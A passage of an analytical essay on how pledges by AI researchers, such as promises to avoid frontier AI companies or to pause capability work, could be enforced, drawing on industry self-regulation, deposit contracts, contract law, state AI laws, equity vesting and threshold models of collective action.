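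A researcher who joins a company after promising never to work there has clearly broken the pledge and probably can't hide it. But the people who mind most are likely to be former colleagues, and the new employer won't mind at all. The researcher would have much more to lose if their next grant had to come from a foundation that supported the pledge.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that a whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Similarly, a signer who publicly breaks a pledge may do less harm to their own career than to the campaign and the people who kept their word.

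### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried relying on reputation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% in 1980. In 1989 its trade association launched Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt a set of principles and more than 100 management practices. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and a board member described the programme's enforcement as soft. The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it hadn't expelled any, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can penalise one another.

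King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether self-regulation worked without formal penalties. They used data on toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

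Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but with that control the estimate depends only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. So there is fairly good evidence that membership didn't speed up improvement, but much weaker evidence that it slowed it.

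The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members kept to about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have directed outside pressure towards non-members. They also describe how a shared standard can act as a "smoke screen" that makes clean and dirty firms look alike, so outsiders don't know whom to blame.

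Later studies of the same programme gave mixed results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger published two in 2013. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, they tried to account for which firms chose to join, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, their main estimate was that membership reduced accidents by about 3 a year per 100 plants, or 69%, although another method gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Perhaps companies tried harder to prevent accidents because an explosion is very hard to hide and damages their own property.

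The association began requiring outside certification in 2005. Andrew King, a co-author of the original study, wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry had also designed a system for disciplining members, and that newer research seemed to show a benefit. However, the paper he cites came out in 2005, too early to measure the effect of compulsory certification.

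Studies with later data found no benefit from certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. If membership had already prevented most avoidable accidents, certification would have had little left to improve. The emissions result is more worrying but not very surprising, because the auditors certified management systems, and a company can have an excellent one without reducing its pollution.

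King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body, which the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The institute twice gave its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The regulator could notice a breach, judge it, and take away something the company badly wanted. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so the regulator may not fully explain the institute's success. Still, King and Lenox's tentative conclusion that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders" seems right, though the certification studies suggest that outsiders need more than information.

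### Putting money at stake

A deposit penalizes a signer who breaks a pledge even if nobody else cares, because the signer agreed in advance to lose the money. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested deposits with smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered randomly chosen smokers an account where they could deposit money for six months but not withdraw it. Anyone who then passed a urine test for nicotine got the money back, while anyone who failed or skipped the test lost it to charity.

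Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) signed up. By the end they had deposited about 550 pesos ($11) on average, roughly 20% of a month's income. The bank gave everyone in the study a surprise test after a year, when no deposits were at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how the researchers counted people who didn't take the test. This is a large effect, since only about 9% to 15% of people in the study passed. It lasted at least six months after the contract ended.

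Even so, about two-thirds of the people who signed failed the six-month test and lost their money. Only 14 of the 29 who passed did so again at twelve months. Another 7 people passed at twelve months after failing at six.

These counts don't fit easily with the estimated effect. An extra 3.4 points among 781 people is about 27 people, but only 21 signers passed the final test. Even if none of the 21 would have quit without the contract, they couldn't account for the whole effect. Either the offer also helped some smokers who turned it down, which Giné and colleagues consider possible, or luck made the contract look somewhat better than it was. (Karlan and Zinman also had roles at a company that offers commitment contracts.)

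Smokers who sign such a contract usually want to stop smoking, and need help resisting a small temptation many times. A researcher may face a single enormous temptation. In the first section's inequality, a deposit D that the signer loses if others detect a breach adds p × D to the cost of breaking the pledge. The deposit that exactly offsets a job offer is

D = (B − I − V) / p − S

The table keeps that section's values for discomfort (30), colleagues' restraint (20) and reputational penalty (80), all in thousands of dollars a year.

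| Yearly gain from the new job | Chance of detection | Deposit that offsets one year's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 20% | $70,000 |
| $400,000 | 20% | $1,670,000 |
| $400,000 | 100% | $270,000 |

Making the breach easy to detect lowers the required deposit by $1.4 million here, so a deposit suits a promise not to work for a named company much better than a promise not to do a certain kind of work. But even $270,000 covers only one year, because the signer can lose the deposit only once but would receive the higher salary every year. If the pledge has three years left, and the other costs also recur each year, the deposit has to be $810,000.

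Very few researchers would sign that. The average smoker's deposit, scaled to an income of $200,000, would be about $3,300, and only 11% of smokers signed up even at that level. Researchers would also have to deposit the money before knowing whether any offer would come, and would risk losing it over a disputed breach. If a panel wrongly found 2% of honest signers in breach each year, a $270,000 deposit would cost an honest signer an average of $5,400 a year. The scheme would therefore select strongly for the very rich and people who expected no offers.

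Small deposits could still help when the temptation to break a pledge is small. A $200 deposit might well sway a signer of the Elsevier boycott who is choosing between two similar journals.

### What a court would enforce

Courts in England and the United States generally don't enforce a promise unless the other side gives or promises something in exchange, which is called consideration. Someone who signs an open pledge usually gets nothing in exchange, and it may be unclear who the other side is. Ten researchers who promise one another to refuse certain work come closer to having an enforceable contract, since each promise could be consideration for the others, but a court would also ask whether they intended to create a legal obligation. English law also lets people make a promise binding without consideration by signing a formal document called a deed.

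Reliance on a promise can sometimes substitute for consideration, particularly in the United States. If a researcher promises an institute three years of work, and the institute rents a laboratory because of that promise, a court might make the researcher cover some of the institute's losses. A member of the public who only felt reassured by the researcher's signature would have no such claim. In England, people can usually use reliance to defend against a claim but not to bring one.

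Signers who sued over a broken pledge might gain little even if they won. Damages normally compensate for a loss, and the other signers would struggle to show that they lost money when one of them joined an AI company. Courts are also reluctant to order people to do a job or to keep them out of one. California, where several frontier AI companies have their headquarters, voids most contracts that stop someone from practising a lawful profession.

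A promise to donate money is much easier to enforce. Founders Pledge, a charity that works with entrepreneurs, asks them to sign a legally binding agreement to give away a chosen percentage of what they personally make from selling their company. A founder who pledged 5% and made $10 million would owe $500,000. The sale is documented, the founder has the cash when the debt falls due, and a court can order payment. The Giving What We Can pledge, by contrast, is a declaration that members are expected to keep as a matter of conscience. The legal difference may matter less in practice, because a charity that sued its donors would soon struggle to recruit new ones.

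A researcher could use this design by agreeing to donate half of any extra pay from a job the pledge rules out. They would still be free to take the job, but a California court might decide that a large enough payment was in effect a restriction on work.

### State laws on safety frameworks

As Wang and colleagues point out, the commitments AI companies made to the White House came with no penalties. California, New York and Illinois have since made one kind of promise enforceable by requiring large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The dates and penalties below come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

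| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly |

As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. Illinois's governor signed the newest of the three laws on 6 July (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

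The fines are small for companies of this size, since a first violation could cost the smallest company covered at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue. Illinois's audits may matter more. A developer must give its auditor access to unredacted documents, may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result, and must publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's attorney general, who alone can sue, will then have an informed outsider's account of any breach.

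Companies can still rewrite their frameworks, but in Illinois they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law therefore doesn't hold a company to its original promise, but makes it harder to drop part of it silently. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* notes that the audits check whether a company follows its framework, not whether the framework is good enough. Under a draft federal bill from June 2026, audits would have covered both, but the bill would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Transformer expected resistance in both parties to stop it.

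### Penalising concealment

A law that held individual researchers to their pledges would be a bad idea, because signers would have less freedom to work than colleagues who hadn't signed. That would give researchers an obvious reason never to sign. Professional bodies can discipline their members, but most AI researchers don't need to belong to one.

Even private penalties deter people from signing, and they punish someone who honestly concludes that the pledge was a mistake as harshly as someone who broke it for money. A researcher might come to believe that safety work inside a company does more good than staying out. If leaving the pledge costs $270,000, they will either act against their own judgement or hide what they are doing.

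The best reply is to borrow from the rule on changing frameworks and let signers leave whenever they like by posting a dated notice. They would pay a penalty only if they broke the pledge while claiming to keep it. This wouldn't restrict anyone's choice of job. It could be legally enforceable if a foundation wrote it into a grant agreement, because the grant would be consideration. Grantees would have to return some of the money if they lied about keeping the pledge, but not if they withdrew openly.

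The penalty for hiding a breach has to be fairly large to make honesty the better option. Suppose a signer who leaves openly loses 20 units of goodwill. A signer who hides a breach loses the same 20 only if caught, but then also incurs the penalty K. If the chance of being caught is p, hiding is worse when p × (20 + K) is more than 20. With the 24% chance of detection from the earlier registry example, K has to be above 63, about three times the loss from leaving openly. With a 50% chance, K only has to be above 20.

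The drawback is that people will leave more often. In year four of the first section's example, the new job is worth 80 to the researcher. They would take it, because the losses from leaving openly total only 70 (30 from discomfort, 20 from lost goodwill and 20 from losing colleagues' restraint). A heavy penalty on every breach might have kept them, if they had still been willing to sign.

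## Pay, equity and alternative jobs

When researchers sign a pledge, they can't know how much keeping it will cost them. In the first section's example, the gain from breaking the pledge rose from $60,000 to $80,000 a year when a better offer came. At frontier AI companies, the gain can now be millions of dollars.

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire leading researchers from its competitors. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer of about $125 million over four years and accepted when Meta roughly doubled it. According to the Wall Street Journal, Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, refused a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta disputed that description of the offer. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later.

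Very few people get offers like these, but ordinary pay is high too. OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million per person (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). About £1.5 million of that £2.3 million was in shares.

### Vesting, lock-ups and tender offers

Employees usually earn their shares gradually, which is called vesting. A typical grant vests over four years, with a quarter of the shares vesting at the end of the first year and the rest in instalments after that. Employees who leave lose any shares that haven't vested.

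Vested shares in a private company can still be hard to sell. In a tender offer, staff can sell some of them at a set price, to investors or back to the company. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that OpenAI has held at least eight tender offers in five years, paying employees more than $9 billion. Anthropic held its first in May 2025. A signer who plans to leave has a reason to wait for the next sale, and by then a few more shares will be about to vest, which is another reason to stay.

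A lock-up is an agreement that stops existing shareholders from selling for a while after a company lists on a stock exchange. If it treats current and former employees alike, it gives employees no reason to stay.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Its staff held options and restricted stock units (promises of shares once they vest) over shares worth $232.5 billion at that price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That is an average of about $43.9 million for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. Staff would pay an average of $2.91 a share to exercise the options, which would reduce the total by about $5 billion.

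The average is far above what a typical employee holds. In *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, Cameron (2026) cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million, and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. If so, the median employee holds around $10 million. Some of the awards probably belong to people who have already left, and many presumably haven't vested.

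Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. More shares come out of lock-up in stages over the following year. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), citing the prospectus, reports that former employees could also sell on the first day. A researcher who resigned a week before the listing would therefore have lost only their unvested shares, and could have sold some of the vested ones that day.

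The value of equity can change greatly after someone signs a pledge. By Wilson's account, investors valued Anthropic at $58 billion before its May 2025 share sale. At the listing it was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 26 times as much. The price of each share rose by less because the company had issued new ones, but an unvested grant worth $500,000 in May 2025 could have been worth well over $5 million by November 2026.

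### Leaving before and after vesting

Suppose a researcher publicly promises to leave any employer that starts a certain kind of project, then joins an AI company with no plans for one. The company grants the researcher 40,000 shares, worth $10 each. A quarter vest after a year, and the rest vest monthly over the next three years. Later the share price rises to $80, and the company starts such a project.

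| Leaves after | Shares kept | Shares lost | Loss if the price is $10 | Loss if the price is $80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 months | 0 | 40,000 | $400,000 | $3,200,000 |
| 12 months | 10,000 | 30,000 | $300,000 | $2,400,000 |
| 36 months | 30,000 | 10,000 | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| 48 months | 40,000 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

At $80 a share, a researcher who is about to resign after 11 months can gain $800,000 by waiting one more month. Only a very principled person would not wait, and a pledge to leave within 30 days would at least allow the delay.

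Most of the loss in the table is pay for future work, but it still counts towards B, the gain from breaking the pledge. If the researcher's next best job has a salary $250,000 a year lower, leaving after 36 months costs $1.05 million over the following year, while leaving after 48 months costs $250,000. In the first section's example, everything that held the researcher to the pledge in year one added up to $90,000.

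Many employers also give new grants before the old ones run out, because people tend to leave when they have nothing left to vest. If this researcher receives another 10,000 shares after three years, vesting monthly over four years, 7,500 of them will still be unvested a year later. Leaving after 48 months would then cost $850,000 rather than $250,000. If the employer keeps giving new grants, someone who waits until leaving costs little may wait a very long time.

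### OpenAI's exit agreements

Vested equity is normally safe when someone leaves a company, but at OpenAI it was at risk until 2024. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity.

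Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said the equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it. Piper then published company documents, some bearing Altman's signature, that contained similar provisions. Within days OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual, and said it would remove such terms from its exit paperwork.

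OpenAI also had some control over when former staff could sell. CNBC reported in June 2024 that the company had let current employees sell up to $10 million of shares in earlier tender offers, but former employees only $2 million. OpenAI said it would treat both groups the same from then on.

These terms mattered most to people whose pledge included speaking out, as the Never Again pledge did. Even if they resigned after all their shares had vested, they would still have had to choose between their shares and their pledge. OpenAI doesn't seem to have cancelled anyone's shares, but the threat would have deterred anyone who believed it.

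### Visas and computing power

Leaving is harder for researchers whose right to stay in the country depends on their job. In the United States, someone on an H-1B, a common work visa for specialists, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave. A citizen can resign and spend a year looking for a job at a nonprofit, but a colleague on a visa who signed the same pledge may have to take the first job that comes with sponsorship. The employers that can sponsor quickest are often other large companies.

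Researchers may also be unable to continue their work elsewhere. Some experiments need enormous computing power or access to unreleased models, and frontier companies have nearly all of both. Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor whom Cameron quotes, said that Anthropic alone has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. A salary grant from a foundation can't replace these resources, so B can stay high even for a researcher who doesn't care much about money.

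### When money makes leaving easier

Money a researcher has already banked doesn't count towards B, since they keep it whether they stay or go. It can even make B smaller, because another million dollars matters less to someone who is already rich. Economists often assume that the benefit of wealth grows with its logarithm. On that assumption, an extra $1 million is worth about 19 times as much to someone with $200,000 (ln 6 = 1.79) as to someone with $10 million (ln 1.1 = 0.095).

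Being able to sell shares also removes a practical obstacle to leaving. At many companies, people who leave must pay for their vested options within about three months or lose them. At Anthropic's average exercise price, someone with 100,000 options would need $291,000, and might also owe tax on a paper gain. If the shares trade publicly, the employee can sell some to pay for the rest.

Companies arrange share sales for the opposite reason, to keep their staff. Wilson says employees become frustrated when they have paper wealth they can't spend, and that regular sales relieve this frustration. Both effects are probably real, because a sale makes staying more pleasant for people who like the work while letting those who don't afford to leave. On listing day, Palazzolo asked in The Information which effect would be stronger (*Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*),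 but two weeks of trading is far too short a period to tell.

Unsold shares also affect companies' promises. If a company stops developing more capable models, its shares will probably fall, so staff who own a lot of them have a reason to oppose a pause. An online essay, *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, argues that staff who build the most capable models could respond to a pause by joining a competitor, and that companies which expect this have a strong incentive never to pause. The essay suggests warning staff early and offering them other projects or paid leave. Readers commenting on it proposed paying staff mainly in money that would keep its value during a pause, and buying back shares that staff already own. Tender offers already let staff sell some of their shares, but those who sell are usually still waiting for others to vest.

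Newly rich employees can improve other people's outside options as well as their own. Guggenheim (2026) describes in *AI's Economic Reckoning* a July event in San Francisco titled "What should we do with all this money?", which Anthropic employees attended, and notes that many of the company's staff had joined a donation-matching programme. Someone with the average Anthropic holding of $44 million who sold the permitted 10% on the first day would have had $4.4 million before tax. If the donor wanted to support people who had left AI companies, that could pay 17 researchers $250,000 each for a year.

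### The resignations of autumn 2026

Two researchers left Anthropic shortly before the listing. One of them, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation on 7 September after three years of research into training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and urged researchers at AI companies to consider whether to "take this moment to call for different conditions" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Nolan doesn't mention a new employer.

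Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about ten days earlier to join METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models. Benton (2026) explains the choice of METR in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Benton thinks governments and the public won't restrain AI companies while they can't see what the companies are doing, and wants to show that independent checks are possible.

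How much either researcher gave up in unvested shares doesn't seem to be public. Anthropic had already filed confidentially to go public, so both probably knew that a large gain was close. Their departures are good evidence that moral objections can outweigh a lot of money for some people. Neither is known to have signed a pledge, so their departures aren't evidence that pledges can have the same effect.

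On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked others to follow. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) named an alternative employer, LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that he founded to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. At $500,000 per researcher per year, including some computing, that would support 100 people for four years. LawZero is a serious alternative for the people it hires, but Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees.

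### The case for staying

Many people who share Bengio's fears think leaving makes things worse. Benton writes that former colleagues feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people will take their place if they stop.

When worried researchers resign, a company may replace them with people who are less worried. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom are very worried about its work. Half of the worried ones resign, and the company replaces them with people of whom 5% are very worried. The number of very worried researchers falls from 200 to 105. If each replacement is 5% less productive, the company's research slows by only 0.5%. The company has become much less careful, and it may now be less willing to report accidents or support regulation.

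People who stay can also criticise their employer. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with some of Coxon's claims and added that the company didn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also backed some of the claims. Their statements were more convincing because both were senior and knew the current work.

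Bengio concedes there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources. But he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to release. Leaving can also change a company. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign its exit agreement. This helped expose the agreements, and thousands of staff were better protected as a result.

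The assumption that a replacement would be nearly as good is also doubtful for some researchers. A company that offers somebody $250 million presumably doesn't believe the next applicant would be only 5% worse. So the case for staying seems fairly strong for a safety researcher who can delay a release, but weak for a star who mainly makes models more capable. The case is weaker still if the worried researchers would otherwise leave together, since a company can't easily replace a hundred specialists at once.

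Whatever its merits, the argument can make pledges easier to break. A signer who has promised to leave, and would lose $3 million by doing so, can decide that staying does more good. This lowers I, the discomfort of breaking the promise, just when B is highest. Bengio admits he once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. A signer could guard against this by writing down, before any large grant arrives, what they expect to achieve by staying and by when. If the date passes and none of it has happened, the argument for staying will be harder to believe.

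### What people give up for work they approve of

Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, measured how much pay scientists would give up for work they liked. He surveyed biologists finishing postdoctoral posts, many of whom had several job offers, and compared the offers each person received. Employers that let scientists publish and follow their own research interests offered roughly a fifth to a quarter less pay. The difference appeared only when he compared offers to the same person, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom.

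A discount of that size wouldn't cover the pay gap in AI. Someone who would give up a quarter of a $1 million package for work they liked better would still want $750,000, which few nonprofits pay. Stern also studied researchers' taste for doing science, and that taste could easily keep an AI researcher at a frontier company, where the most interesting experiments are.

Other economists have studied the extra pay that people want for work they object to. Robert Frank (1996), in *What Price the Moral High Ground?*, asked Cornell students to choose between pairs of similar jobs. Nearly nine in ten would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society than for Camel cigarettes, and on average they wanted about $24,000 a year more to work for Camel. The question was hypothetical, and some of the students would probably have accepted less if Camel had made them a real offer.

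Schneider, Brun and Weber (2020), in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work*, found that jobs people considered immoral paid more in labour-market records, and that immoral work also earned a premium in a laboratory experiment. The people who minded such work least were the most likely to do it. This weakens the hope that pledges will deprive a company of staff, because the company can raise pay until enough people who don't object apply, though the pledges would still make the work more expensive.

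AI companies would compete for scarce skills even if researchers had no moral objection to the work, so high pay doesn't show that researchers think it immoral. Nobody seems to have measured how much less AI researchers would accept to avoid work they object to, or how often signers of a pledge have turned down an offer because of it. Stern's method would suit measuring the pay difference, because strong candidates often have offers from several companies and a university. Investigators could ask candidates to rate how objectionable they found each job before asking about the pay.

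It also seems that no one knows whether wealth makes AI researchers more likely to leave. A study could use Anthropic's listing to find out, by comparing early employees, whose shares had mostly vested by November 2026, with people in similar jobs who joined two years later. It would check whether the gap in their resignation rates widened after each date on which employees could sell shares. Professional networking sites would show roughly who left and when, but only Anthropic could supply the vesting dates.

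## Pledges that depend on others joining

A researcher who can afford to leave an AI company may still see no point in being the only one to go. Conditional pledges address this by taking effect only when enough other people have signed. They work well for people who fear acting alone, but much less well for people who are tempted to let others make the sacrifice.

### Assurance and free-riding

Suppose researchers at several companies are considering stopping work for a few months. One of them values a successful pause at 100, whether or not they take part. Taking part would cost them 40, mostly in lost pay and the risk of losing their job.

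| | Too few others stop | Enough others stop, and nobody minds a holdout | Enough others stop, and a holdout loses 70 in colleagues' respect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher stops | −40 | 60 | 60 |
| The researcher keeps working | 0 | 100 | 30 |

If holdouts lose their colleagues' respect, the researcher prefers to do whatever the others do, and the only risk is the −40 payoff from stopping work when too few others do. Economists call this an assurance problem. A conditional pledge solves it because nobody stops work until enough people have signed.

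If nobody minds a holdout, the researcher does better by working, whatever the others do. A threshold doesn't remove this incentive to free-ride, because working while the others pause is still worth 100 and pausing with them is worth 60. The threshold helps only if the researcher's own signature might trigger the pause. Suppose the chance of that is 1%, and the chance that the others will reach the threshold anyway is 30%. On average, signing then gains 0.6 (1% of 60) and loses 12 (30% of the 40-point difference). Among five close colleagues, each signature is much more likely to be decisive, and everyone would notice who kept working.

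### How one person can stop a cascade

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, examines how people wait for others to act before acting themselves. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act first, the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

In his example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1, and those two are enough for the person with threshold 2. Eventually all 100 take part. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the person with threshold 0 would still act, but nobody would follow, because everybody else would be waiting for at least two people. This change would raise the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51.

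Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state the general rule in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. Everyone joins only if, for every *L* from 0 to 99, more than *L* people have a threshold of *L* or less. The changed group fails at *L* = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less. An outsider who saw one person protesting alone would probably conclude, wrongly, that the other 99 didn't care.

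A conditional pledge can repair the broken cascade because nobody has to go first. An organiser could privately ask each person for their threshold, then look for the largest group in which everyone's threshold is met. In the changed group, that is all 100 people, since each would be joined by 99 others.

The cascade also runs in reverse. Suppose that all 100 people in the original group have stopped work, and the person with threshold 0 accepts an enormous job offer and goes back to work. The person with threshold 99 now sees only 98 others taking part, and leaves. The person with threshold 98 then sees only 97, and so on until nobody remains. If the person with threshold 50 had left instead, the departures would have stopped with 50 people still taking part. If the person with threshold 99 had left, nobody would have followed. Such a pledge therefore loses the most people when its most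 committed signer leaves.

Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. When Macy and Evtushenko added a little randomness to each person's decisions in a threshold model, groups behaved more predictably, because somebody would often act early by chance and bridge a gap in the thresholds. But people could also drop out by chance, which made others more likely to drop out. It helps if a pledge has more members than anyone's threshold requires. If 100 people have joined and nobody's threshold is above 80, the first 19 can leave without anyone following them.

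### Szilard and the fission papers

In early 1939 physicists were learning that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris group was working on the same question, and suggested that physicists might have to keep such results to themselves.

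Joliot's group published anyway, reporting in *Nature* on 18 March that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found the same thing in separate experiments at Columbia University. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay printing them. Fermi disliked the secrecy but went along with it.

At the end of March the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who was working with Szilard, cabled Paris to propose that everyone keep sending papers to journals, which would hold them back while the cooperating laboratories exchanged manuscripts. British physicists were willing to take part. Joliot's group replied that the plan was very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported some related work. Szilard's side answered that the reported work was harmless. Joliot decided to publish anyway, and the American papers came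 out in mid-April. On 22 April the French group published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. That month, German physicists wrote to their government about uranium's possible uses.

Joliot said he objected because he doubted that the Americans could stop everyone from publishing. But his group was also ahead and would get the credit if it published while its rivals held back, so better assurances might not have persuaded him.

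Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement suggesting that graphite would work in a reactor. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a committee under the US National Research Council, and American journal editors agreed to send it papers on fission before printing them. This voluntary arrangement started too late to stop the *Physical Review* from publishing the discovery of element 93 in June, which dismayed British physicists, but it mostly held after that.

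The committee reduced both problems. Each author could see that the others had to go through the same editors, so nobody was withholding papers alone. Authors also kept their claim to priority. When the *Physical Review* printed several of the withheld papers in 1946, it included the dates it had received them. The war also helped, since it had made the danger obvious, and the fall of France had ended the work in Paris.

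### Free Our Knowledge

Researchers who want to leave expensive journals fear moving alone. The Taper's *New OA Pledge* (2020) applies a parable by the economist Ted Bergstrom to publishing. In the parable, anarchists keep returning to the same expensive town for their annual meeting because each expects to find the others there. A boycott such as the Cost of Knowledge helps scholars agree to stop using one set of journals, but they also have to agree on where to publish instead.

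Project Free Our Knowledge built a website where researchers can make conditional pledges. A pledge stays inactive and anonymous until the number of signers reaches a set threshold. The project then names all the signers and tells them to carry out the promise together. Anonymity protects junior researchers while the outcome is uncertain, and naming everyone makes free-riding more embarrassing. Campaigns can set the threshold within a research field, so that a biologist doesn't have to wait for physicists. The site also has some pledges that take effect immediately.

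The Center for Open Science's *Take the Preregistration Pledge with Project Free Our Knowledge* promoted a campaign for preregistration, the practice of publicly recording the plan for a study before carrying it out. Another campaign, which asked neuroscientists to share their research code, began at a 2021 event called Brainhack, according to *An open code pledge for the neuroscience community* (2023). The organisers started with simple actions and small thresholds, such as 100 pledges, to have a good chance of reaching them.

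There don't seem to be any published results on how many signers kept their pledge. Thresholds within fields would allow an unusually good test of whether a pledge changes behavior once it takes effect. Researchers could compare signers in fields that only just reached the threshold with signers in fields that only just missed it. Both groups were willing to sign, so if the first group then shared much more code, a selection effect would be unlikely to explain the difference.

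One drawback of small thresholds is that they give signatories little added protection. A neuroscientist can already share code alone at little risk, and 99 other signatories scattered around the world won't change what a hiring committee thinks of code sharing.

### A conditional walkout and a resignation agreement

A May 2026 proposal, which borrowed from a halt on research into "mirror life", would have AI researchers promise to stop work that makes AI more capable for a set number of months. The pause would begin once enough researchers at each of the frontier companies had signed. Signers could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposer suggested seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, but left the number of signers needed and the length of the pause to be decided through a survey of researchers.

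A website would publish a running total for each company under a false label, for example 27 at "Org A" and 98 at "Org B". Signers could then see when a total was nearing the trigger and prepare, while the false labels would hide which company's staff were most rebellious.

A pledge that takes effect only once enough people have signed at every company would be very hard to trigger. Suppose each of seven companies independently has a 70% chance of getting enough signers. There is an 8% chance that all seven do (0.7⁷), and a 65% chance that at least five do. Bad news about AI would probably affect every company at once, so the true difference may be smaller, but requiring unanimity still lets one reluctant workforce block everyone. However, any companies left out of the requirement would keep working. One reader of the proposal estimated that the less trustworthy developers were two to five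 months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause without them would give them the lead.

The proposer wanted signers to be able to revoke their pledge, particularly if they changed employer. That is sensible, but if signers could revoke at any time, they would be most tempted to do so just before the trigger, when the promise is about to become hard to keep. It would help to warn signers when the total came close and give them a week to leave, after which their promises would be final.

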